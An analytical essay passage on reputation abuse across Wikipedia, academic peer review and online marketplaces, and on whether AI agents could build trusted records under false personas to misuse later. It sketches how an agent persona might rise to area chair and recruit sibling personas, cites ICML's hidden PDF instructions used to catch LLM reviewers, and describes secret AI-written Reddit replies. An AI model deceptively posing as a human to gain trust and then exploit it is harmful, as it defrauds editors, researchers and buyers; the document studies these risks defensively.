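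At two minutes an edit, a person would need about 17 hours of dull work to make 500 edits, and another 17 for a second account. An agent could easily correct 17 spelling mistakes a day on each of a hundred accounts, and each would look like it belonged to a hobbyist with half an hour free every evening. In a discussion that began in February 2026, some Wikipedia editors argued that the old rule against bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that the rule is based on speed and volume, and an agent can work at a human pace.

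The automatic thresholds were probably always better at stopping impatient people than dishonest ones. They stop most vandals, who won't wait a month, and slow down banned editors who want to resume an argument on a restricted page. But the software can't distinguish 500 thoughtful edits from 500 added commas, so other editors have to. They are most likely to check an account's edits once it starts causing trouble, when it already has access.

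### What a public history can and can't do

Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, and any editor can undo a bad change in moments. ISD's *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022) attributes the site's resilience against vandalism to this openness, together with page protection and patrols by people and bots. Abuse can last longer where few people are watching. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a small, largely dormant German wiki, and used it as a message board for about two months. On Wikipedia, patrollers noticed TomWikiAssist within days of its first articles, if The Wikipedian's dates are correct.

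Wikipedia is a less attractive target than a software package for an attacker who wants a single dramatic act. A rogue administrator could delete prominent pages and block many people, but other administrators could reverse most of it the same day. This may be one reason why Lourdes's career ended in an argument rather than a catastrophe.

Investigators are scarcer than patrollers. In April 2024 there were 54 CheckUsers, or one for every 1,300 extended confirmed accounts, and Wikipedia normally appoints new ones about once a year. An internet address helps catch someone who carelessly runs two accounts from the same house, but it helps much less against residential proxies. Wikipedia could block more of the services that hide addresses, but honest people use them too. In 2021, Artoria2e5 and colleagues passed on a warning that a new privacy feature might get 3–5% of editors using Apple's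 Safari browser blocked.

The number of active administrators has also been falling. It averaged between 446 and 447 in November 2023, a record low at the time, and The Signpost (2026) reported a new drop in April 2026. The election that ended before its 1 November issue added nine administrators. A community this short of administrators has good reason to welcome a capable, polite candidate with thousands of edits, as Lasse Collin did to welcome Jia Tan.

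Slanted coverage is a more serious danger than sabotage. ISD leaves open the question of how vulnerable Wikipedia is to subtler manipulation over longer periods. An editor with an agenda can remove a criticism as badly sourced in March, add a flattering newspaper profile in June, and argue in September that a scandal takes up too much of the article. Each edit might follow the rules. As with Benabou and Laroque's market manipulators, other people can't be sure that any one edit was dishonest, so the editor never has to lose their whole reputation at once.

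People have tried cruder versions of this for years. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, quote a *New York Times* report on the team Jeffrey Epstein hired to improve his image after he left jail in 2009. The team used networks of sockpuppets to get changes to his article past administrators. (The *Times* also reported attempts to hack administrators' accounts, which Bluerasberry and colleagues doubt.) The sockpuppets apparently relied on numbers and concealment. A single well-regarded editor might do the same with less risk and, after earning the autopatrolled right, could also write new articles unchecked.

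If investigators did unmask such an editor, they could use the public history to list every change the account had made, but somebody would have to reread those changes to find the slanted ones. For an account as busy as Eostrix, that would take another 700 hours at two minutes an edit. Reverting everything would be quicker, but it would also remove the good edits that had made the editor trusted.

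## Peer review

Anyone can read a Wikipedia editor's history, but a peer reviewer's record is mostly secret. Journals and conferences ask researchers to judge papers before publication, usually without pay and without revealing their names to the authors. Dishonest researchers have got into this system under other people's names, and some journal editors appear to have abused positions they held under their real names.

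### What reviewers and editors can do

A reviewer reads a paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it. At big conferences, software assigns the papers, partly by comparing them with each reviewer's publications and partly by "bids", in which reviewers say which submissions they would like to review. Several people review each paper, so one recommendation seldom decides the outcome. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) simulated a conference where pairs of strangers agree to bid on each other's papers and score them generously. The arrangement raised a participant's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%.

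Area chairs have more influence than the reviewers they oversee. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had 1,728 of them in 2026 for 24,661 submissions, or about one for every 14 papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes area chairs as recruiting reviewers, leading discussions and recommending decisions, under the supervision of senior area chairs. A journal editor may both choose the reviewers and make the decision. Some journals also publish special issues on a single theme. Social Science Space reports that unpaid guest editors typically run these, and that researchers can propose one. A good proposal may therefore let someone influence a whole batch of papers without first spending years on lesser duties.

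A dishonest reviewer may not even damage their reputation. Honest reviewers often disagree, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference, in which a paper's acceptance depended a lot on who reviewed it. A generous score for a friend's mediocre paper looks like an ordinary disagreement, so the reviewer can do the same again next year.

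### Borrowed names

In July 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 articles from the engineering journal *Journal of Vibration and Control* after uncovering a peer review ring centred on a researcher in Taiwan. The ring used invented and assumed reviewer identities, with as many as 130 email addresses. At least once, the researcher reviewed their own paper under an alias. The journal identified reviewers by name and email address, so anyone who controlled an address could review under the name attached to it.

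A decade later, much the same thing happened at AI conferences. OpenReview is a non-profit platform that handles reviewing for more than 2,000 conferences and workshops. Its staff investigated suspected fraud at several AI conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found 94 false profiles. A dishonest researcher would sign up under another researcher's name, affiliation and publications, try to get assigned their own paper, and review it favourably. Some created several profiles to improve their chances. The organisers checked whether reviewers were qualified, but the false profiles passed because the researchers being impersonated were qualified.

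All 94 profiles had a confirmed email address, meaning that somebody had clicked on a link OpenReview sent there. Ninety-two of the addresses belonged to reputable universities, and two used the domains of institutions that no longer exist. But confirmation proves only that somebody controls the address. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, and in many of these cases the impostor had one that resembled the name of somebody else at the institution.

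These impostors used a reputation that somebody else had spent years building instead of earning trust themselves. This resembles an account takeover, although the victim may never have had an account on the platform. But Shah and colleagues point out that many conferences import their reviewer lists from previous years, so an undetected impostor could receive invitations indefinitely. After a few years of ordinary reviews, the false profile would have a good record of its own.

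### The editors at PLOS ONE

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that editors had helped bad papers into print. Its main source was PLOS ONE, a very large journal that names the editor responsible for each article. Since 2006, the journal had published 276,956 articles, accepted by 18,329 editors, and had retracted 702 of those articles. The study also counted articles with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly point out problems in published research.

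For each editor, Richardson and colleagues calculated how likely it was that chance alone would produce so many retractions. They treated every article as having the average retraction risk for its year and worked out the probability of each possible total (a Poisson binomial test). Suppose an editor accepted 40 articles from a year in which the journal later retracted one article in 200. The expected number of retractions is 0.2, and the chance of four or more is about 1 in 20,000. With 18,329 editors, that could easily happen to somebody innocent, so they adjusted the threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged editors to 5%.

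The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments. The total was 45, or 0.25% of all editors, after allowing for overlaps and including editors whose own papers went to flagged colleagues unusually often. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. These percentages imply that the journal has retracted about 6% of the articles they accepted, compared with about 0.2% of those accepted by other editors. One flagged editor had handled 852 articles.

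Twenty-five of the 45 editors had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One group, with members in four countries, served between 2020 and 2023 and sent most of their submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, with nearly identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. The same test flagged 53 editors at ten Hindawi journals. It also flagged 84 conferences of the engineering society IEEE for unusual numbers of retractions.

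Richardson (2025) writes in a blog post, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, that editors abuse their positions to collude with authors. That is probably the best explanation for the group that handled one another's papers, but it is less certain for all 45 editors. The 30.2% figure is partly a result of the study picking many of the editors for having too many retractions. PLOS ONE's own investigations also affect the count. In 2022, the journal announced more than 100 retractions for manipulated peer review and said it would evaluate the editors involved (Retraction Watch, *PLOS ONE to retract more than 100 papers for manipulated peer review*, 2022). Once investigators suspect a network, they are likely to look at everything it handled, while equally bad editors elsewhere may go unnoticed.

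An honest editor could also work in a field that attracts fraud. Richardson and colleagues found that retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% to 4% across closely related subfields of RNA biology. They had enough data to test whether such differences explained the PLOS ONE results only in cell biology, where the conclusions held. Authors could also recommend editors, so a careless editor might attract dishonest authors without colluding with them. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Footprints of a fraudulent system* describes an investigation by *Nature*'s journalists, who found that five editors had handled 15% of PLOS ONE's retracted articles. The journalists found evidence of negligence as well as collusion.

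None of this shows why anyone became an editor. Some may have taken the role intending to accept bad papers. Others may have taken bribes later, since agents for paper mills (businesses that sell mass-produced, often fabricated research papers) have offered them to editors. A few years of sound decisions followed by a run of bad ones could equally come from an editor who planned the abuse from the start or an honest one who later became corrupt. An editor who accepted bad papers from the first month would not have built trust first, at least at that journal.

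### Reviews written by AI

Many reviewers now use LLMs, with or without permission. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. It classified 21% of them (15,899) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in such findings, but when it tested its detector on reviews from 2022, it found that the detector never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text.

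In 2026, each ICML reviewer worked under one of two rules on LLM use. One banned LLMs completely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one prohibited use. The survey was voluntary, and not all of its 1,486 respondents were reviewers.

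The organisers also hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that told any LLM reading them to include two unusual phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap was easy to avoid and may have caught only the most careless reviewers. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, which is low compared with the share of reviewers who admitted breaking the ban.

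Rules on reviewers' use of LLMs differ widely between venues. According to Kim and colleagues, the computer-vision conference CVPR banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2026, while *Nature* permits help with language. In 2025, NeurIPS also let reviewers use LLMs to understand concepts. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use in 2026 and held them responsible for the output. AAAI, another AI conference, commissioned a clearly labelled AI review of each of 22,977 papers to accompany the human reviews.

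Researchers disagree about whether AI reviews are any good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found them better than those of well-paid experts on every measure the researchers could construct. But it also cites a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT as a judge, and that the former editors they consulted hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Li adds that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal review cycle, where authors have to answer every comment. Li also describes seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper.

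An impostor's reviews would only have to impress the area chair, which may be easier than helping the authors. In the ICML data, reviews that were 1,000 characters longer tended to be rated about 0.2 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. That could be because thorough reviewers write more. But Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

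### How an agent could become a trusted reviewer

Neither the figures on AI-written reviews nor the ICML survey shows agents building reputations as reviewers under their own personas. The figures describe text, and the survey describes people who used LLMs for work they had agreed to do. How an agent might build such a reputation is a projection, but a plausible one because conferences are short of reviewers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference and tripled its program committee to 28,000 people. ICML's area chairs invited 486 additional reviewers while reviewing was under way.

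Area chairs remember reviewers who supply missing reviews just before a deadline. An AI agent could accept every such request, return a detailed report within the hour, and reply patiently to the authors' objections, which might take a human reviewer a weekend. After a few conferences, the agent's persona would have a reputation for being prompt and careful, and organisers might ask it to serve as an area chair. It could then invite reviewers, including other personas run by the same operator.

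The persona would first need a publication record, because organisers look at a candidate's papers or seniority. Agents can help write papers, but publishing under a new name takes time and exposes the papers to scrutiny. It would be easier for a real researcher to let an agent do the reviewing. The researcher's name, papers and affiliation would be genuine, and even proof that a real person owned the account wouldn't reveal the arrangement.

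Reviews that take less effort to write could also make it easier for people to trade favours. In Xing and Brian's model, a deal between two strangers to praise each other's papers should collapse, because writing a convincing, flattering report takes effort, risks punishment and does nothing for the reviewer's own paper, which the partner judges separately. The deal can survive because conference deadlines recur and authors see their own reviews, so a cheated partner can refuse to cooperate next time. Reducing the effort makes the deal more worthwhile to keep. In the simulation, 68.2% of reviewers could sustain it when they wrote the reports by hand, and 91.9% could with a machine's help. An operator who controls both personas wouldn't need a partner's trust.

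The damage would be harder to undo than on Wikipedia. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud* (2025) reports that, in data through 2020, journals had retracted only 28.7% of suspected paper-mill products. So a corrupt area chair or guest editor might lose their post while most of the papers they let through stayed in the literature.

### A record that few people can see

Conferences and journals hide reviewers' names so that authors can't retaliate for a negative review. As a result, an editor usually can't find out how a reviewer behaved elsewhere, and an author who receives a suspicious report can't look up the reviewer's other reports. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* states that the conference keeps the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other venues on request. Such a list helps only against people who have already been caught.

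The Richardson study was possible because PLOS ONE publishes its editors' names. For IEEE's conferences, Richardson and colleagues couldn't get editors' names in a usable form, so they tested each conference as a whole. Journals that keep their editors' names private may look cleaner only because outsiders can't run the test.

Making everything public would create problems of its own. In November 2025, a software bug at OpenReview exposed who had written and reviewed which papers at several conferences, and some people responded by calling for fully open review. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ICLR submissions that had been posted online before review with submissions whose authors were hard for reviewers to look up. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, but over the full range of prestige they rose 0.06 to 0.19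 points more in the first group, on a ten-point scale, depending on which authors the calculation used. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that revealing authors' names would give well-known researchers a further small advantage. Publishing only the reviewers' names would avoid this, but reviewers would again fear retaliation. A platform that serves many conferences could instead let a few trusted staff compare reviewers' records privately.

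### Random assignment, verified affiliations and collusion detection

Assignment software normally looks for the best overall match between papers and reviewers' expertise. Randomised assignment limits the probability that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper, so nobody can count on reviewing a friend's work. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) reports that OpenReview has offered randomised assignment since 2021 and that AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023.

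In Xing and Brian's simulation, the strongest manipulation they tested got the colluder the intended paper 67.3% of the time, and the method cut this to 31.1%. The method also lowered the quality of honest reviewers' matches by 3.2%, compared with the 5–15% loss they report from the original 2020 study. An alternative that forbids two people from reviewing each other's papers did not lower match quality, but the colluder still succeeded 66.5% of the time.

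These losses are measured by how well the reviewers' expertise fits the papers, not by how good the reviews are. A slightly worse match might not affect a review, or it might mean that nobody notices a serious error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* proposes using the randomness to find out, since it produces pairings the software would otherwise never choose.

Randomisation is weaker against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 31.1% chance and the attempts are independent, three attempts have a 67.3% chance of succeeding at least once, as good as a single attempt without randomisation. Xing and Brian find that randomisation has a second benefit, because a colluder can no longer tell whether a partner who didn't get the paper was unlucky or never bid for it. This should break up partnerships between strangers, but it wouldn't affect an operator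 running both accounts. Randomisation also does little about an area chair who can invite reviewers directly for specific papers, as ICML's could.

Requiring a university email address would have stopped few of the impostors at OpenReview, and it would exclude legitimate reviewers who don't have one. Shah and colleagues say there are a surprising number of such reviewers, but don't measure how losing them would affect the quality of reviews. They prefer to check that reviewers submitted their earlier papers from the same account or email address, which would make it much harder to claim somebody else's publications. For newcomers with no such history, they suggest vouching, with consequences for people who vouch for impostors. Neither measure would expose a researcher who earned their own record and then misused it.

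Collusion detectors don't change how reviewers are matched to papers, so their main drawbacks are the time investigators spend and the risk of false accusations. Xing and Brian tested four kinds, each set to wrongly flag 5% of honest reviewers. None scored above 0.322 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of colluders caught with the share of accusations that are correct. In their simulated conference of 9,000 reviewers, 450 of whom were colluding, the 5% rate would put about 430 honest reviewers under suspicion.

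Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues got better results by looking at groups in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026). Their method removes all the reviews by a suspected group, recalculates which papers the conference would accept, and compares the change with the effect of removing random groups of the same size. Using scores from ICLR 2021 with simulated collusion added, a combination of three such tests caught nearly all colluding groups once they had about 20 members. Each test wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest groups. Rabinovitz and colleagues had to invent the assignments of reviewers to papers because the reviewers' identities were secret. They also warn that fabricated profiles may escape the step that picks out groups to test. An operator running 20 personas for one purpose might still leave a detectable pattern, but one or two well-regarded reviewers who occasionally favour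 a paper probably wouldn't.

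## Online marketplaces

A seller's reputation has a market price, unlike a peer reviewer's. Researchers can compare what buyers pay sellers with different records and track a seller's sales before and after a complaint. Marketplaces therefore provide the best measurements of what a reputation is worth and how people use it up.

### What a good record earns

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. Co-author John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with one negative rating. He opened seven new seller accounts with no feedback and made up 200 pairs of similar lots. He chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his established name and which under a new one. He listed the two lots two weeks apart, with the same starting price, information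 and service.

Over twelve weeks, 63% of the lots under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those under the new names. After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 19%. Some of the premium may come from old customers who recognised Swanson's name. People who had already left him feedback accounted for 24% of the bidding under his established name and 11% under the new ones.

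An 8% premium gives a seller only a modest reason to stay honest. Suppose a dealer like Swanson sells $750 worth of postcards a week, about $56 of which comes from having a good reputation. If the dealer took a week's payments and sent nothing, they would save perhaps $400 in cards and postage. If they then had to trade under a new name, lower prices would cancel that gain in about seven weeks. This would deter a dealer who plans to sell for years, but not one who is about to stop.

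The experiment also shows how easily one person can run several personas. Swanson used ordinary listing software and gave each new account its own email address and style of listing. No bidder told the researchers that they had noticed anything.

In a second experiment, the researchers bought from three of the new accounts through invented buyers and left one or two negative ratings on each. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was small, but at the time eBay showed only the number of positive ratings minus negative ones beside each listing, and Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never looked at the details.

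Buyers were ignoring useful information. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no others received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers who already had exactly one neutral or negative rating.

### After the first complaint, and before the exit

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a panel of eBay sellers. A typical seller's sales grew 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank 8% a week after it. If both rates lasted for ten weeks, weekly sales would end up 63% higher without a negative rating and 57% lower after one. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect.

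This looks like a harsher punishment than the postcard experiment found, but the two studies measured different things. Swanson gave the same good service whatever an account's record, while real sellers may not. In an earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu propose a model in which a seller makes less effort after the first negative rating because there is less reputation left to protect. Some of the lost sales may therefore result from the seller's reduced effort. Resnick and colleagues cite that earlier version as finding that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began showing it in 2003.

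Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received negative ratings more often just before leaving than over their careers as a whole. Some may have decided to leave and stopped sending goods. Others may have fallen ill or lost a supplier, disappointed their customers and then given up. Ratings alone don't distinguish these cases, so the rise in complaints shows that a seller's last weeks are risky for buyers, but not how many sellers planned to cheat them.

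The earlier version also describes sellers who "buy" a reputation by collecting favourable feedback as buyers. eBay combined an account's ratings from buying and selling into one score. Someone could buy a hundred cheap items, pay promptly, and start selling with a score of 100, even though paying on time is weak evidence that a person will ship what they sell.

### Two hundred phone cases and ten laptops

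A seller can also build a good record by selling cheap goods honestly, then use it to defraud buyers of expensive ones. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) calls this value imbalance, and it arises wherever a system gives every rating the same weight. Suppose a seller delivers 200 phone cases at $2 each, losing 50 cents on every one, then takes payment for ten laptops at $800 each and sends nothing. The record costs $100 to build, and the fraud brings in $8,000.

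| | Before the fraud | After all ten buyers complain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings minus negative ratings | 200 | 190 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 100% | 95% |
| Estimated chance that the next sale is honest | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| Share of goods delivered, by value | 100% | 5% |

The third row uses the Beta Reputation System, a common statistical method that estimates the chance of honesty as (*h* + 1)/(*h* + *d* + 2), where *h* is the number of honest sales and *d* the number of dishonest ones. A newcomer with no sales scores 50%, so the laptop thief would still rank far above an honest newcomer.

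The thief also benefits from what Kerr and Cohen call reputation lag. Buyers expect to wait for a parcel, so all ten can order before the first one realises that nothing is coming. In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, buyers learned 14 days after paying whether a seller had cheated them. Strategic cheats succeeded against several published reputation systems without knowing which one they faced, even though every simulated buyer reported honestly. Keeping the scoring formula secret would therefore have given those markets little protection.

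One remedy is to give recent sales more weight. Fan, Tan and Whinston concluded that popular feedback systems didn't give sellers a lasting incentive to be honest, and proposed exponential smoothing, in which each new rating replaces a fixed fraction of the old score. If that fraction is 5%, ten bad ratings in a row bring a perfect score down to about 60%, instead of the 95% in the table. But the score also recovers quickly, and selling thirty more phone cases would bring it back above 90%. Fan and colleagues also adapted the method to products of different value, which should make cheap sales less useful for repairing a record.

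Another remedy requires sellers to put up trust in proportion to the price of what they sell. In a system called Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen describe, a seller earns units of trust through honest sales. Each new sale ties up some of those units until the buyer reports back, and a seller who cheats loses them. If every dollar of honest trade earned one unit and every dollar of new goods required one, selling 200 phone cases at $2 each would earn 400 units, not enough to offer a single $800 laptop. But a seller with steady trade builds up spare units, and can use them to cheat without hurting the rest of the business. The system also doesn't deter a seller who already plans to leave.

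Bazaar, a system by Post, Shah and Mislove, treats past successful sales as links in a network and calculates how much trust can flow through it from a buyer to a seller. Fifty fake accounts that trade only with one another can build strong links among themselves, but little trust will reach them from anyone else. The phone-case seller would be harder to stop this way because it has dealt with 200 real customers.

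### Reputations for sale on Taobao

Sellers on Taobao, China's largest marketplace for small traders, could pay people to make fake purchases that improved their reputation. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues infiltrated five websites that arranged these purchases. Over two months in early 2014, they recorded 219,165 fake-purchase jobs from 11,130 sellers, for goods worth about $3.5 million.

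A fake purchase looked much like a real one. A worker paid for the item and chatted with the seller, who entered a tracking number but usually sent nothing. A few days later, the worker confirmed that the goods had arrived and gave the seller the top rating. The worker then got the money back, plus a small fee.

Taobao gave sellers one point for each completed sale with a good rating. Xu and colleagues compared clothing shops that paid for fake purchases with randomly chosen clothing shops of similar age. The typical paying shop gained between 22 and 30 points in four weeks, while the typical random shop gained none. The most successful quarter of paying shops gained roughly ten times as many points as the most successful quarter of random shops. But about half of the random shops apparently made no sales all month, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of fake purchases by including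 many owners who were making little effort to sell.

Taobao penalised 89 (2.2%) of the 4,109 paying shops that the researchers could identify, though it may have caught more after the study ended. It may also have had conflicting incentives about catching them. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) points out that a for-profit platform decides for itself whether to publish ratings faithfully and remove fake reviews, and may put its own interests first. Nothing in the Taobao data shows that this happened there.

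One of the websites also sold points in bulk to sellers who handed over control of their shops. It charged $96 for 251 points and $2,080 for 10,001. Xu and colleagues tracked 12 shops that used the service. Each received its points within a day, though Taobao later reset two of the shops' scores to zero. After the points arrived, scores stayed flat for 10 to 15 days, which suggests that the new reputation didn't immediately attract customers.

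The laptop thief could have skipped the phone cases and bought the $96 package. An impostor therefore has a reason to build a genuine record only where faking one is harder or more likely to fail.

AI agents could take over the workers' part of this business, including the chat and the review. In 2014, that would have saved less than half the cost of a fake purchase. The websites charged sellers an average of 28 to 38 cents a job and kept a fifth of it, while a tracking number for physical goods cost at least 40 cents. Workers also needed established accounts and had to tie up their money for several days. Xu and colleagues argue that delivery is the only real difference between a fake purchase and a genuine one, and suggest that Taobao check tracking numbers with the shipping companies. This check would work equally well against fake purchases by humans and by AI agents.

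### Agents with ratings

AI agents can also be sellers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the study of the ERC-8004 feedback system mentioned earlier, covers the system's first three and a half months, to 13 May 2026, on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains (shared public ledgers).

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
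| Share with a valid registration and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid feedback once suspect ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay transaction fees, and the ledger shows which account sent it first. To identify suspect reviewers, the researchers looked up each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and flagged groups of reviewers whose funding traced back to the same account.

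Unrelated people might get their first coins from the same exchange or platform, so a shared funder doesn't prove fraud. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving them the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like software than independent customers. The motive is less clear. Among agents that had both suspect and other ratings, the suspect ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. Someone may have been attacking competitors, or posting ratings in bulk without caring much about the scores.

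Faking a rating is easy because the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. The system stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from another account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The built-in score is also a plain average, with practically no limit on how high or low a rating can be. To move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *τ*, a reviewer needs a single new rating of

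(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Posting a rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. (The system's designers expected other services to filter the ratings and calculate better scores, but the reviewer reputations they hoped for don't exist yet.)

Little money was at stake, however. On Base, the median agent whose income the researchers could trace had received 70 cents, and the mean was about $17. The researchers didn't establish whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score, or whether people or AI agents posted the suspect ratings. Their results show that the scores are unreliable, but provide little evidence about whether agents build up a good record in order to betray customers.

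*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends linking every rating to a verifiable payment or task. The fake purchases on Taobao involved real payments, which suggests that proof of payment wouldn't be enough. An operator with two accounts could pay itself, post the rating and lose only the transaction fees. The paper also suggests limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder, which would make operators work harder to hide the connection between their accounts.

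### Escrow, delayed payout and guarantees

On the eBay that Resnick and colleagues studied, buyers normally paid before receiving the goods. Few people used the available escrow services, which hold the payment until the buyer accepts the goods, so much of a buyer's protection came from the seller's rating. A market can make ratings less important by changing who holds the money and who bears the loss.

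If an escrow service held the $8,000 for the ten laptops, a seller who sent nothing would not be paid, however good their record. They could still send laptops with faults that take a month to appear. A market can also delay every payout by, say, three weeks. If buyers discover non-delivery after two weeks, as in Kerr and Cohen's simulation, they can complain before the market pays the seller.

With a buyer guarantee, the platform refunds the customer and tries to recover the money from the seller. The platform then bears the loss, so it has a reason to notice when a phone-case seller suddenly lists ten laptops, and it can see every order the seller has taken. Buyers have less need to study the seller's ratings.

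These protections also burden honest people. A three-week delay would tie up $2,250 for a seller with $750 a week in sales, which is hardest on newcomers with little cash. Dishonest buyers can also abuse refunds. Some sellers on the Taobao fake-purchase sites required workers to leave a deposit, in case the workers took their fee and then also demanded a refund from Taobao.

Escrow does not prevent fake ratings when the buyer and seller are working together. Taobao's escrow service, Alipay, handled fake purchases like any others and released the money once the worker posing as the buyer confirmed delivery.

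*Tempting the Agent* describes ERC-8183, a form of escrow for AI agents that was proposed as a standard in February 2026. A client pays for a job in advance, an agent submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the payment or refund it. This could stop an agent from taking the fee and disappearing, but it would help less if the agent delivered working code with a flaw that nobody noticed until after the payment. The client would also have to trust the evaluator.

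Whoever holds the escrow money can disappear with it, which is known as an exit scam. The fake-purchase websites held deposits from both sellers and workers, and Xu and colleagues cite reports that at least two of them disappeared with millions of dollars. Darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal goods to anonymous customers, have the same weakness. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest, closed the site and vanished with bitcoin that press reports valued at about $12 million.

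An escrow operator could steal everything its customers have on deposit, and that total grows as more people come to trust the operator. Alipay's customers can at least complain to a known company that is subject to the law. Evolution's customers didn't know who ran it, and could hardly have reported a missing drug order to the police.

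## Whether AI agents change the human pattern

Few people have the skill, patience and motive to do what Jia Tan did to XZ Utils. The argument that AI agents will make such attacks common has five premises:

1. Agents can produce work that open institutions accept.
2. They work cheaply enough for one operator to build many records at once.
3. Either the operator or the agent can keep to a plan for months.
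4. Institutions turn good records into power without a fresh check.
5. When somebody exposes one persona, the operator's other personas survive.

A single patient impostor needs to do acceptable work, keep to a plan over a long period, and find an institution that promotes people on their record. Such impostors are rare, but they could become common if they were cheap to run and catching one did not expose the others.

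### Small fixes and real authority

Open-source projects accept a good deal of agents' work, as the merge rates showed, sometimes without knowing it. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human in one dataset disclosed an agent's help in their own text.

But having a pull request accepted doesn't give a developer commit rights, which fewer than 2% of outside developers get in a typical popular project. Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests, and no one has reported that it became a maintainer of any project. Some maintainers reject correct work if it is trivial. Neil closed the three spelling corrections partly to avoid setting a precedent of accepting changes that improve nothing.

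This objection is strong for well-staffed projects but weak for neglected ones. Jia Tan had publicly contributed only a few small patches when Lasse Collin called them practically a co-maintainer, and event-stream's new owner got control after sending an email. In both cases the newcomer's record mattered less than the maintainer's need for help. An operator who can't impress the maintainers of a well-staffed project could look for a neglected one.

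### The Zurich experiment, 2024–2025

The best evidence on how much standing AI accounts can gain when people think the accounts are human comes from Reddit. On the forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there.

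The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions, according to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. In the third, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. A researcher read every comment before it was posted.

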